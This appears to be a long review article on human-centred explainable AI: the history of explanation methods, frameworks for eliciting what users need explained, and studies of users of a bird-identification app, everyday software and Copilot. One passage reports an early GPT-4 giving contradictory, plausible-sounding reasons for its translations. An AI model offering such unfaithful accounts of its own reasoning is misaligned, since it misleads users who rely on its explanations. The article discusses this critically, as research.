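# Human-Centred Explainable AI: What Explanations Should Contain and How They Fit Context and Everyday Tasks

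## What an explanation of AI is, and why researchers turned to the people who receive it

Explainable AI is the research field that tries to make artificial intelligence understandable to people. In this field, an explanation is information given to a person to help them understand an AI system or one of its outputs, such as the facts that weighed most in a loan refusal or a paragraph on what a system can and cannot do. Researchers have built such explanations since the 1970s, and for most of that time they based the content on what they could show of the system. Human-centred explainable AI instead bases the content on the needs, tasks and settings of the people who receive the explanation, many of them lay users, who use AI without training in it.

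Researchers often use "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" interchangeably, according to *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, a review of 100 articles by Zhang, An and colleagues (2025). Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, avoid this ambiguity by defining explanation broadly as anything that helps people understand a system. This includes information about its training data, accuracy and uncertainty as well as its internal workings, and users ask about all of these.

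### Whole models, single outputs, and something to act on

A global explanation describes a whole model, and a local explanation accounts for one output. Liao and Varshney give the example of a doctor with an AI system that assesses patients' risk. While learning to use the system, the doctor wants an overview of how it behaves. When treating a patient, the doctor wants to know why the system assessed that patient's risk as it did. Even many local explanations do not provide the overview, according to Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a literature review for a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA. Local explanations give reasons for single cases, but people need to know how the system works in general to anticipate what it will do next.

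Some models are easy to explain both globally and locally. A small decision tree is its own global explanation, and one path through it is a local explanation. A large neural network offers nothing comparable, so researchers use methods that approximate its behaviour after the fact. The most common result is a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how much it pushed the output up or down. A counterfactual explanation instead states what would have had to be different for the output to change. Because these methods approximate, it is always uncertain how faithful their explanations are, meaning how well they describe what actually produced the output.

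Knowing how a system works is also different from knowing what to do about it. In *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, Liao and Wortman Vaughan (2023) separate mechanistic understanding, of the parts and processes inside a system, from functional understanding, of what the system can do and where it falls short. They treat both as means to an end, such as fixing the model, contesting its decision or acting on its output. A patient with a high predicted risk of disease may read an accurate list of contributing factors and still not know what to change. Showing people more of the mechanism can even hinder them. In earlier work that Liao and Wortman Vaughan describe, people who saw the internals of a simple linear regression became worse at catching the model's mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in.

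### From expert systems to neural networks

The first explanations came with expert systems, programs of the 1970s and 1980s that applied rules obtained from human specialists. MYCIN, one of the earliest, diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended antibiotics. Its knowledge consisted of if-then rules, so its developers could produce an explanation by translating the relevant rules into English. One rule, which Mueller and colleagues quote, stated that a patient with an infection who lives in California's San Joaquin Valley may have a fungal infection. A doctor could see from this which facts MYCIN had used. But MYCIN had no information about why living in the valley mattered, so its explanations could not include the reason.

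XPLAIN, a later medical program, gave similar explanations in another form. When it requested a blood calcium value, the user could type "Why?" and see the program's current goal, which was to check for sensitivities as a step towards starting therapy. The computer scientists Moore and Swartout called the assumption behind such answers the "recap as explanation" myth. A true summary of a program's steps might not interest the reader, or might make no sense to them.

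Moore and Swartout also noted that when physicians ranked 15 abilities they might want in a diagnostic system, explaining its decisions came first and never making an incorrect diagnosis came fourteenth. Several researchers of the time thought poor explanations kept expert systems in general from being used. For MYCIN, however, Mueller and colleagues list practical obstacles: somebody had to type in all the patient data, the wards had no computer terminals, and a consultation took 20 minutes.

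From the mid-1980s, researchers tried to fit explanations to the individual, often in tutoring programs that inferred what students knew from their actions. Some ideas that now look recent already existed; MYCIN's users, for example, could ask why it had not reached a different conclusion. Expert systems then fell out of favour, and work on explanation dwindled with them for roughly two decades, a period Mueller and colleagues call the "Explainability Winter".

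By the mid-2010s, neural networks were spreading into practical use, and often their own developers could not explain how the networks arrived at an output. A large literature on new explanation methods followed, much of it written by researchers for other researchers. Mueller and colleagues saw this as a return to the first generation's approach of exposing a system's inner workings. This was now harder because a neural network holds no specialist's rules to translate.

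### The complaint about intuition

Mostly, the people who built these methods also decided whether the results were any good. In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) argued that AI researchers were designing explanations for themselves. They borrowed the phrase "the inmates running the asylum" from the software designer Alan Cooper, who had used it of programmers who design software for themselves. Their evidence was a quick scan of papers that a 2017 workshop on explainable AI had listed as related work. Of the 17 papers they judged to be on topic, four cited relevant social science, and only one really built a model on it. Of the 14 they could score for testing, four used data from human behaviour, though later summaries sometimes give this number as zero. The three researchers called the scan only illustrative, which seems right.

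Eight years later, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) published a far larger count in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Working with a librarian, they found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database, of which only 253 contained terms that suggested an evaluation with people. They checked those 253 by hand and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, included some kind of human study.

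That percentage is probably too low. It treats every paper outside the 253 as untested, although nobody checked them, and the search would have missed studies that described their participants in other words. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that about one in five had evaluated with users. They reply that even a tenfold error would leave the share at only 7%. Their result for the papers they did check is harder to dispute. Of the 237 on-topic papers, 109 used the vocabulary of human evaluation but tested nobody. Some of the studies that did involve people asked them little more than whether they found the method explainable, yes or no.

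### How people explain things to each other

AI researchers could draw on other disciplines that had long studied explanation, instead of relying on their own intuition. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. The review appeared as a preprint in 2017 and as a journal article in 2019. Researchers in 2026 still cite its description of explanations as contrastive, selective and social.

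People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, called the foil. An explanation that answers this question is "contrastive". Miller and colleagues give the example of a Mr Jones, who opens a window. "Because he was hot" does not help someone who wondered why he did not turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that equally well. A contrastive explanation of an AI output says why this output occurred and not a particular alternative. It can be easier to give because it only has to cover the differences between the two cases. But people seldom state the foil, so a system has to find out what it is or guess.

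Selection means choosing one or two causes from many. Miller imagines a program that labels pictures of arthropods, and a user who asks why it labelled one a spider and not a beetle. The answer is that the animal has eight legs, while beetles have six. Spiders and beetles also differ in their eyes and wings in the example, but the answer leaves these out because one difference is enough.

Explanations are social in that they pass knowledge from one party to another, usually in conversation, and depend on what the explainer thinks the other person already believes. In Miller's imagined dialogue, the user goes on to ask how the program connects eight legs with spiders, and then why it did not choose an octopus. Each answer has to build on what the user has already heard. Miller also warns that people find a statistical regularity unsatisfying as an explanation unless it is accompanied by a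 cause.

These findings describe how people explain things to one another. Applying them to machines rests largely on the argument that people attribute human-like traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect the same sort of explanation from them. This is plausible, but only experiments with AI systems can test it. Mueller and colleagues also caution that most of the psychological studies they reviewed used either college students solving simplified problems or schoolchildren. And a system that imitated the explanations people like could easily mislead them, because people prefer simple explanations even over more probable ones.

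### "Explainable to whom?"

The social sciences supplied a general description of the person who receives an explanation, but Ehsan and Riedl (2020), in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, wanted a more particular one. They asked "explainable to whom?" Their simplest example is a self-driving car, whose engineer and passenger need to know different things. They proposed the name "human-centred explainable AI" for an approach that starts with this question.

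Their case study used the arcade game *Frogger*, in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. Sixty people explained their moves aloud as they played, which produced more than 2,000 moves paired with reasons. A neural network trained on these pairs generated reasons for the moves of a game-playing program. One version of the network received only the patch of screen around the frog, which was all the playing program used, and another received the whole screen. Participants watched videos of the frog with both kinds of commentary and preferred the more detailed reasons from the whole-screen version when the context allowed.

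That preference is uncomfortable because the whole-screen version could cite cars and logs that had played no part in the program's choice. Ehsan and Riedl openly accept this. In their view, an explanation need not show precisely how a model works, provided it gives people useful information in an accessible form. The study could not establish whether the information was useful, because participants only watched and gave opinions. They had no decisions of their own to make, so a false reason had no consequences for them.

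"Human-centred" therefore has to mean more than wording that people like, and it does in the rest of the proposal. Ehsan and Riedl point out that people mostly encounter consequential AI inside organisations, among colleagues they answer to. They describe a hospital where a program sets the order in which radiologists read their cases, so a mistake can leave an emergency trauma patient waiting. Designers usually want an explanation to win the user's trust, but an explanation that prompts reasonable doubt may be more useful there. They recommend working this out with the radiologists, which is slow and needs the hospital's agreement.

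### When the model writes the explanation

Until a few years ago, someone had to build an explanation for users to read. Now users can ask a language model why it gave an answer and get a written reason. Liao and Wortman Vaughan observed in 2023 that people were taking such replies as the model's explanation, although training a model to produce plausible text does not guarantee that its reasons are faithful to how it produced the answer.

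One example comes from an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. A user asks it to translate "The doctor is here" into Portuguese, then asks why it chose the masculine noun. It replies that the masculine is usually the default, and when the user asks for exceptions, it lists "teacher" among them. In a new session, the user asks it to translate "The teacher is here". It chooses the masculine noun again and gives the same reason, which contradicts its earlier list. Most readers who saw only one of these explanations would be satisfied with it. People also tend to trust a model more simply because it gives an explanation, so fluent explanations are a danger in themselves.

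Newer results are more favourable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports tests in which other models had to predict a language model's behaviour, with and without its explanations. The explanations raised the accuracy of the predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, expresses doubt that such explanations reflect real introspection. It objects, among other things, that tests based on a single run prove little, because the same prompt can produce a different output and a different explanation on another run. The two papers may disagree less than they appear to, since an explanation can help someone predict a model's behaviour without being a record of how the model reached its answer. People might also benefit more or less from the explanations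 than the models that made the predictions did.

What researchers try to explain has also been changing. In *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)*, Ehsan, Watkins and colleagues (2024) asked whether opening the black box was still a realistic goal with language models. The sixth workshop in the series, also titled *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)*, turned to agents, AI systems that plan several steps and use tools with real consequences. Its organisers want users to understand what chain of actions an agent could set off, but concede that this is difficult to do with their own frameworks.

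### Context and task

An explanation need is something a person wants or has to know about a system to continue what they are doing. Whether an explanation meets that need depends largely on two properties.

Contextual grounding ties an explanation to facts about the setting where a person uses it, such as knowledge of the subject, the person's circumstances or the organisation around them. *Tell Me Why, When, and How* (2026), a study of how older adults perceive explanations from conversational AI, includes explanations that draw on the user's earlier conversations. For example, an assistant that suggests an early night might explain that the user had mentioned sleeping badly, whereas an ungrounded explanation would give general facts about sleep.

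Task relevance is how much an explanation bears on what its reader has to decide or do next. Someone researching a report with an AI search engine must decide which claims to repeat, so it helps to know where each claim came from. That information is of little use to someone who asked for a poem.

Researchers have not settled what an explanation should contain for a given person with a given task. HCI International's *On the importance of explanation content for explainable AI* (2026) announced a workshop for July of that year to draw up a research agenda on this question. A second question is what evidence shows that context and fit with the task make a difference. Asking people whether they liked an explanation will not answer it. *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring, Uncertainty Triggers* (2026) separates ratings of liking, clarity and trust from understanding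 that holds up in a task, partly because earlier experiments found that explanations can lead people to follow an AI's advice more often, whether or not the advice is right.

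## Finding out what people want explained

Before a team decides what an explanation should contain, it has to find out what its users need to know. There is still no standard way to do this, according to *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025). Most methods treat an explanation need as a question a person has about the system. A team can start with a ready-made list of such questions, then interview users, watch them work with a prototype, and study the logs once the product is in use.

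### Lists of questions

By 2010 the computing researchers Brian Lim and Anind Dey had crowdsourced questions about imagined situations with context-aware applications and sorted them into types, producing a list that later work on AI built on. Context-aware applications respond to circumstances they sense. For example, a phone might mute itself when its owner enters a meeting. The owner might ask what the phone has detected, why it muted itself, why it did not ring for an urgent call, what it would do if the meeting ended early, how it decides in general, how certain it is that this is a meeting, and how to control it.

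In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) adapted these types to machine learning. They surveyed the forms of explanation that existing algorithms could produce, such as feature attributions, simplified decision trees and similar past cases, and worked out which question each form could answer. Lim and Dey's "how", "why", "why not" and "what if" carried over directly. They also identified two new questions, which ask what would have to change for the model to give a different result and how much could change without altering the result. They then added three categories for facts about the training data, the output and the model's performance.

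They called the result the XAI question bank (XAI is short for explainable AI). The sample questions below apply its nine categories to a program that predicts late deliveries.

| Category | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Input | Where did the training data come from? |
| Output | What kind of output does the system give? |
| Performance | What kinds of mistakes does it make? |
| How | How does it make predictions in general? |
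| Why | Why does it predict that this delivery will be late? |
| Why not | Why does it not predict that the delivery will be on time? |
| What if | What would it predict if another carrier took the delivery? |
| How to be that | What would have to change for it to predict an on-time arrival? |
| How to still be this | What could change without altering the prediction? |

Liao and colleagues then used the bank in interviews with 20 designers and other practitioners at IBM, nearly all of whom worked on different AI products. The practitioners listed the questions their own users asked before going through cards with the bank's categories, so they could name questions the bank lacked. The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the nine categories. The researchers set aside 22 of the other 46 because they applied to a single product, such as a request for an article's summary.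 From the remaining 24 they drew five further forms of question, including how the system would change over time and what a technical term meant.

"Why" questions came up for every product and often ranked at the top, especially for surprising outputs. Questions about performance repeatedly ranked at the bottom. The practitioners doubted that lay users could learn much from an accuracy figure, and some thought that small differences in accuracy would not change how anyone used the product. The practitioners also ranked questions about hypothetical changes low and mentioned only three that users had asked.

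A question alone does not show what the person wants to do with the answer. In supply chain management software that one practitioner worked on, users ask why a delivery will be late because the reason determines what they do next. They can do nothing about the weather, but they might solve a smaller problem with a quick phone call.

All of this comes from what practitioners remembered about their users. The practitioners worked for one company, mostly on products for analysis and decision support, and Liao and colleagues do not claim to give a complete account of what users need.

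### Asking the users

*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) describes a procedure in which a team collects questions from users, sorts and ranks them, looks for techniques that could answer them, and then designs and revises an interface. The main trial began in 2020 with a team from a technology company that was working with a large hospital on an AI system to predict patients' risk of events such as an unplanned hospital stay.

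The team interviewed nine doctors and research nurses, five from the hospital and four recruited within the company. The interviewers first asked how participants already assessed risk and how an AI system might help, so that everyone had a concrete task in mind. They then asked what participants would want to understand about such a system, what questions it should answer when it showed a patient's risk, and what else it would have to answer before they felt comfortable using it. If the purpose of a participant's question was not obvious, the interviewers also asked why the person wanted to know and what a good answer would look like.

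The nine clinicians came up with 54 questions, between three and twelve each. All nine asked why a patient was at risk, six asked what they could do to reduce the risk, five asked about the training data, and four asked about performance. None of the performance questions mentioned the standard measures. One clinician, for instance, asked which patients the system might work worse for.

These priorities look different from those the IBM practitioners had reported for their users. Two thirds of the clinicians asked how to change the result, which the practitioners had hardly mentioned, and nearly half asked about performance, which the practitioners had put last. The comparison is loose because the clinicians were discussing a single medical product, and the prompt about feeling comfortable probably led to some of the performance questions. Still, the difference is a reason not to rely on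 designers to report what users want explained.

The team derived five requirements from the clinicians' comments on their purposes. Among other things, the design should help clinicians choose a next step and judge whether a particular prediction was reliable. Clinicians asked "why" for four of the five purposes, so purposes and question types did not match one to one.

Designers and engineers then chose a technique for each of the four leading categories. They chose feature attribution for "why" questions, for example. For questions about performance, they chose to show each prediction's uncertainty, because the engineers doubted that general statements about the system's weaknesses would help much.

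The first design listed the changes that would most reduce a patient's predicted risk. It did not meet the team's requirement about next steps because the list included past emergency visits, which nobody can undo. One clinician had said in an interview that suggestions must be practical: "I can't be like, calling everyone born in July". The engineers altered the algorithm to exclude features that nobody can change, and the team linked some of the others to practical help. "Pneumonia risk", for example, led to information about the vaccine and a way to order it. The original list had answered the clinicians' question, and the team saw the problem only because it had also recorded why they were asking.

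Liao and colleagues did not publish the final system or the last round of user research, for proprietary reasons. Their case therefore shows how a team can work with users' questions, but not whether the clinicians made better decisions as a result.

Many teams cannot recruit nine clinicians. The suggested workaround is to use the question bank as a checklist and have a few users mark the questions that apply to them. If no users are available, the team can go through the checklist alone, but it is then guessing what users want explained.

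### Watching people work

Other researchers had adapted the question bank, for instance to survey users of a bird-identification app, but Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) knew of no study that had directly tested how well it covered users' needs. For *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, they watched 12 art historians use imgs.ai, a tool that searches museum collections for visually similar pictures. Each art historian spent about 25 minutes on a search from their own current research, thinking aloud. The researchers deliberately did not encourage them to talk about explanations. Three researchers then labelled the transcripts with the bank's 49 questions and marked anything that fitted none of them as a new question. They did this in four rounds, discussing their labels after each round until they agreed.

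They ended up with 11 new questions. Two formed a new category on the user interface, asking what the system allows a person to do and what a particular button or control does. Four concerned the output, such as which museum a picture came from and why the system displayed pictures before anyone had searched. Two were about settings the user could change. Another two asked how updates had affected the system and whether it learned from the person's searches. The last question, which came up often, was who had made the system and was responsible for it.

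A list of questions based on what explanation algorithms can answer would easily miss these. A feature attribution, for example, contains no information about who built the tool or what a button does. The interviews at IBM added some questions and could have added these, but they were about understanding the AI, and a designer may not count a puzzling button as part of that. Most of the IBM products also supported decisions, whereas a search tool returns many separate items, each with its own origin. This difference probably accounts for several of the new questions about output.

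It is debatable whether a question about a button calls for an explanation of AI. Liao, Gruen and Miller considered some usability guidelines for AI systems relevant to explanation, but found that they gave designers too little to act on. Sipos and colleagues object that designers should recognise a need whether or not they can meet it. That seems right for this stage of the work, because the team can decide later to make the button clearer instead of explaining it.

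The coders also had trouble telling some of the original questions apart. One remark could match both "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?" Sipos and colleagues wrote definitions for all the questions and advise teams to agree on their own definitions before they start. The extended list is also unlikely to be complete, because the study covered only 12 people from one profession and a single tool.

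What people are shown affects what they ask. In *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs*, Burgath, Vahlhaus and colleagues (2026) gave 13 employees of a German company only written use cases, which describe step by step what a user does and how the program responds. Each step had a box beside it where readers could write anything they wanted explained. They recorded 153 needs, of which 67 concerned the system's behaviour and only one concerned the user interface, presumably because they had no interface to look at. The use cases described Microsoft Teams and a program for designing electricity grids, so the study was about software in general rather than AI. AI teams may still find the method useful because it works before anyone has built a prototype.

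The readers noted an average of about 12 needs each in 40 to 50 minutes. Burgath and colleagues cite earlier studies that found about 12 needs per person in a 34-minute interview, five to ten in a focus group of about an hour, and two in an online survey. The comparison is rough because the studies involved different people and programs, and because an empty box beside each of 143 steps encourages people to write something. The researchers still plan to check whether the needs people noted would also arise when they used the software.

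The interview figure comes from *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* (2025), in which Obaidi, Droste and colleagues compared the methods more directly. They used two focus groups, 18 interviews and a survey of 188 people to study one personnel management program at a German IT consulting company. Interviews yielded more distinct needs for the time spent than the other methods. The survey collected the most needs overall, but many were repeats. The researchers recommend combining surveys with interviews.

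### Why people's answers mislead

Asking people whether they would like an explanation is a poor way to find out if they need one. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (Deters, Reinhardt et al., 2025) describes the "why-not mentality", a term from earlier work by some of the same researchers. People accept an explanation because it seems to have no downside, even if they don't need it and it would get in their way. Users who are given the question bank as a checklist may likewise select questions they don't need answered.

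Comparing across situations whether people say they want an explanation is more informative than looking at the overall share who say yes. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) reports a survey in which participants observed a household robot's behaviour, rated how surprising it was on a five-point scale and said whether they wanted an explanation. Each additional point of surprise multiplied the odds of a "yes" by 3.3.

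Open questions avoid suggesting an answer. The survey in *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems* (Droste, Deters and colleagues, 2024) asked people what they had needed explained when using a program in the past. This gives people a real situation to think about, but they may have forgotten what puzzled them. Without a real situation, they have to imagine which explanations they might have wanted, and Deters and colleagues warn that such hypothetical answers are biased too.

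What people want explained also depends on the task. A participant quoted in *Dissecting users' needs for search result explanations* (2024) would want to know why a search engine showed a website about blood pressure, but would not care how it picked a cake recipe. Asking this participant about search engines in general would produce an answer that fitted neither case.

People may also want an explanation in principle but not bother to open it. *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019) describes a tutoring program that gave students hints and optional explanations of those hints. Six users never opened an explanation. Some found the hints clear enough, and others had not wanted explanations. Six people are too few to show who ignores explanations or how often, but a questionnaire that only offered explanations would not have measured the effort of opening one.

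The hardest problem is that people cannot ask about what they do not know. In the healthcare case, participants with more experience of AI asked more questions and covered more subjects, and the one who asked twelve questions had worked with AI extensively. The others may have needed just as much information without knowing that it existed. The IBM practitioners rarely mentioned "what if" questions on their own, but saw uses for the answers once the cards had introduced the idea. One thought that supply chain managers could try different scenarios and compare the costs.

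A team can partly address this by collecting people's spontaneous questions before showing them further examples. It should keep the two sets of answers separate, because the why-not mentality could inflate the second set.

### Logs and reviews

Another approach is to record which explanations people request. In an earlier experiment that Deters and colleagues describe, researchers did this by making explanations available at every point in a program. Since a request takes some effort, this counteracts the why-not mentality. But someone has to write explanations for the whole program in advance, which is impractical for a large system. A language model might now write them on request, although they would not necessarily be faithful to how the program works.

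Deters and colleagues looked instead for signs of confusion that ordinary usage logs could capture. They asked 66 people about explanation needs they had experienced in recently used software, and what they had done at the time. Of the 99 needs that concerned how to operate a program, 82 came with behaviour that software could detect. The most common were navigating back and forth (32 reports) and cancelling an action (24). About 90% of the 35 needs concerning the system's behaviour also came with a detectable sign, but only four of the 15 concerning subject knowledge did, and one of the 11 concerning privacy and security. Someone who does not understand a medical term, or wonders where their data goes, may carry on without doing anything unusual that a log would record.

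The study drew these signs from people's memories and did not test them on real logs. People also navigate back and forth for reasons unrelated to explanations. Even a reliable sign would only show where people have difficulty, so the researchers suggest following up with interviews.

Written feedback contains the user's own words. *Automatic Generation of Explainability Requirements and Software Explanations From User Reviews* (2025) prompts a language model to turn explanation needs found in reviews into requirements and draft explanations. It also cites an automated method, developed with reviews of navigation apps, that detects explanation needs and identifies the team best placed to supply the information. Software can process reviews from far more people than a researcher can interview. But reviews come only from people who choose to write them, and they may not mention what the person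 was trying to do, which an interviewer can ask about.

*Do Users' Explainability Needs in Software Change with Mood?* (2025) recommends asking users directly what they need explained, in surveys or workshops, rather than relying on user profiles alone. It found no significant correlation between general mood or gender and any category of explanation need. Age correlated with only one category, as younger people wanted more explanation of the user interface.

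## What people want to know when they use AI for everyday tasks

Studies of ordinary users often conclude that people want practical help with their task more than an explanation of the algorithm. The evidence partly supports this, but people also ask how an AI system works when they can use the answer, and some who never ask have mistaken beliefs about the system.

### A bird-identification app

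*Help Me Help the AI* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that suggests which bird is in a photo or sound recording. The researchers chose people ranging from beginners to ornithologists, and from those who knew nothing about AI to those who built AI systems. In interviews of about an hour, they asked how each person used the app and what they wanted to know about it, then showed them possible explanations.

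The interviewers first surveyed participants about what they wanted to know, using questions adapted from the XAI question bank. Participants marked the questions they could already answer and those they were curious about. Most or all of them marked every question in one of these ways, including technical ones such as how much data the developers had used, which suggests that people wanted to know everything the survey covered.

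The interviewers then asked how much effort participants would make to find out. Ten of the 20 would not make much effort, though several would read documentation if it was easy to find. Three who built AI systems would have contacted the developers or experimented with the data themselves. Another participant preferred not to know how the app worked: "I don't want to ruin the mystique."

When the conversation turned to using Merlin, the bird identification app, the answers changed again. Kim and colleagues report that all 20 participants wanted information that would help them get better results. Eight wanted to see how confident the app was in an identification so they could decide whether to believe it. Six wanted to know what it could and could not do. Four wanted output detailed enough to check. For example, when several birds sang at once, the app did not show which sound belonged to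 which species, so one participant wanted it to mark when each one sang in the recording. Four people, mostly later in the interview, also wanted to know how to give the app better photos or recordings.

All 20 participants therefore agreed only on a broad theme, and no single request came from more than eight of them. But some had already gone to considerable trouble to get this information, which is stronger evidence of a need than a survey response. Four had played the app other noises, such as different animals or people imitating birds, to see when it would fail. Two had shortened recordings or removed the location to see how the results changed. Another had learned to choose photos that showed a bird from the side, and sometimes adjusted the brightness before uploading them.

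### Four ways to explain a bird

Kim and colleagues had no access to Merlin's models, so they made mock-up explanations for three real identifications, one correct and two wrong. Each participant saw four types of explanation.

| Type | What the mock-up showed | Common complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Red patches over the parts of the photo that counted as evidence | The patches covered too much of the bird |
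| Examples | Similar photos from the training data | They did not show which features mattered |
| Concepts | A list of features, such as a long beak, with a number for each | The features were too general and the numbers confusing |
| Prototypes | Boxes around parts of the bird, matched to similar parts in training photos | The screen was cluttered, and some parts, such as feet, were uninteresting |

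A heatmap is a feature attribution for an image. Ten participants found the heatmaps too coarse or uninformative, and many said the heatmaps just highlighted the bird. A birdwatcher can tell a Marsh Wren from a House Wren by its white eyebrow, so a red patch over most of the wren doesn't help much. One participant asked why the highlighted area was important, which a heatmap cannot show. Two others complained that the heatmaps didn't show them what to do differently next time.

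Heatmaps did help some people understand mistakes. When Merlin misidentified a Marsh Wren as a House Wren, one participant noticed that the heatmap did not highlight the eyebrow. But this participant was an expert on both birds and AI. Someone who needed the app to identify the wren would probably not have known to look for an eyebrow.

Fourteen participants chose the prototypes as their favourite. They liked seeing individual parts of the bird, because birdwatchers also identify birds by such details and teach each other to look for them. Fourteen participants, not all the same ones, wanted to use explanations to get better at identifying birds on their own.

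This complicates the claim that people want practical help more than an account of the algorithm. These participants wanted a technical detail, namely which features the model relied on, because they could look for the same features on their next walk. Kim and colleagues suspect they were interested because Merlin is better at identifying birds than most of its users are. They would not necessarily expect the same interest when AI does something people already find easy, such as recognising a face.

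The preference for prototypes may not carry over to a real system, which might match parts of birds less neatly than the boxes Kim and colleagues drew themselves. Two participants who knew about explanation methods also questioned whether such explanations would be faithful to how the app identified birds.

### Ordinary software

*Explanations in Everyday Software Systems*, a survey by Droste and colleagues, covered a much wider range of programs than the interviews with Merlin users, who had chosen an AI app and agreed to discuss it for an hour. In early 2023, 84 adults each named the three programs they had used most recently, for a total of 252 mentions. They answered open questions about each program, such as whether anything had confused or frustrated them. The researchers identified 315 explanation needs in the answers.

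| Subject of the need | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating or navigating the program | 159 | 50.5% | How to sort e-mails into folders automatically |
| The program's behaviour | 95 | 30.2% | Why events in a shared calendar are inaccessible |
| Subject knowledge | 27 | 8.6% | What a setting called "experimental sharpening" does |
| Privacy and security | 23 | 7.3% | Which personal data the program stores |
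| The user interface | 11 | 3.5% | Why functions moved after an update |

Only 15 of the needs about behaviour, or 4.8% of the total, concerned an algorithm. This figure depends a good deal on how the researchers defined their categories, so it doesn't show that few people care how a program arrives at its results. Another 50 needs concerned unexpected behaviour, such as the problem with the shared calendar, and answering these may also require explaining how the program works. The researchers' own example of an algorithm need came from someone who was unsure what a search function could do. Merlin's users asked for the same kind of information, and Kim and colleagues classed it as practical.

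It also provides little evidence about AI in particular, because most of the software was not AI. Communication programs such as messaging and e-mail made up 94 of the 252 mentions, and web services such as social networks another 56. A question about how to quote a message in a group chat, for example, is not about AI output.

The balance also varied by type of software. Operation and navigation accounted for 75% of the needs in productivity and creative software. In entertainment and education software, which includes streaming services, they accounted for 39.5%, the same share as behaviour. The participants were a convenience sample of people who responded to notices on networking sites and a university bulletin board, and nearly two thirds were men, so the percentages are not estimates for the general public.

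### What people ask in app reviews

App reviewers choose what to mention without a researcher's questions to prompt them. Unterbusch, Sadeghi and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Needs in App Reviews*, developed a set of categories from 1,730 reviews of eight apps, then applied them to a larger collection of 5,564 reviews. They counted a need only if the reviewer explicitly asked a question or requested an explanation, and 285 of the 5,564 reviews (5.1%) met this criterion.

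In 136 of those 285 reviews, the person had a problem that an explanation could not solve. Some reviewers had run into errors, while others were annoyed about a change or a missing feature. One asked why users could add entries to an app's database but not edit or delete them. This reviewer might accept a good reason, but would presumably prefer to be able to delete entries.

The largest group of needs that an explanation might meet was "interaction", with 59 questions. Unterbusch and colleagues use this word for questions about design decisions, the meaning of symbols and how an app calculates a personal result, so the number cannot be compared with the survey's 159 needs about operation and navigation. One reviewer could not understand why their credit score had gone up ten points and then dropped seven. This person did want the algorithm explained, and had a practical reason, since lenders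 use credit scores.

*From App Features to Explanation Needs* (Obaidi, Qengaj and colleagues, 2025) allows a closer comparison with the survey because it uses an extended version of the same categories. In 495 recent reviews of ten apps, the researchers found 69 explanation needs. Of these, 32 concerned the app's behaviour and only 14 its operation or navigation, the reverse of the survey's order. People may be more likely to write a review when an app does something they dislike than when they cannot find a setting. A team that looked only at reviews could therefore underestimate how much help people need with basic operation.

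Obaidi and colleagues also tried to predict explanation needs from app store information, such as price, version and star rating. The predictions were unreliable, so the researchers advise developers to get feedback directly from users.

### When people want no explanation

In 429 of the 495 reviews, the writers expressed no need for an explanation. Some may still have been puzzled by something they did not mention, but other studies have asked users directly when an explanation would be unwelcome.

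Participants in *Dissecting users' needs for search result explanations* saw no need for explanations in day-to-day searches because they did not doubt the results. They also considered explanations unnecessary when a question had a single clear answer, and thought the explanations would clutter the page. They wanted explanations for subjects they had to engage with deeply, or when they had the time and energy to look into something.

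People wanted a similar choice about explanations for recommendations. In *Notion of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Haque, Islam and Mikalef (2023) showed five focus groups (30 people in total) examples of recommended products, homes and films. Participants thought it unlikely that anyone would always want an explanation. They wanted to decide whether to see one and how detailed it should be, with more information available on request. They also wanted explanations to be non-technical.

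They also wanted to know which of their personal data had led to a recommendation, and how well the company protected those data. Some considered other customers' reviews part of the explanation, although they worried that the reviews might be fake. None of this requires explaining how the algorithm works. But the participants were all aged 35 or under, and most were students. The facilitator had also asked what information they would like to see with the recommendations, which encourages people to think of something.

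A survey of 179 students on online degree courses seems to contradict the claim that people have little interest in algorithms. Drzyzga (2026), in *Human and Artificial Intelligence*, asked them how important different kinds of explanation were to them when using AI systems that make recommendations. For each of six kinds, including how the algorithm works, at least half the students who answered chose four or five on a five-point scale. They rated the criteria behind a result highest, with a median of five.

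However, the students were rating AI systems in general, and they gave up nothing by calling an explanation important. Their ratings could reflect the "why-not mentality" that, according to Deters and colleagues, Droste and colleagues had observed in another study. They could also reflect real interest, and the survey cannot distinguish between the two. Drzyzga posted the paper in 2026, but it dates from a 2023 conference, so it is not evidence that people have recently become more interested in algorithms.

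### What users of chatbots believe

People who ask no questions about an AI system may think they already know the answers. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) observed 20 students using Copilot, the AI assistant built into Microsoft's Edge browser. The students thought aloud while they looked up the health benefits and drawbacks of a cooking ingredient and planned a weekend visit to a city. None of them asked Copilot how it produced its answers or what would happen to their data.

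The students had ideas about how Copilot worked, and these shaped their prompts. Some wrote detailed prompts because they thought these would produce more detailed answers. Others split their questions into short prompts because they thought Copilot would miss details in a long one. When an answer was poor, students frequently blamed how they had written the prompt. Many also believed that repeating a question later would produce the same answer if the sources had not changed, although a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

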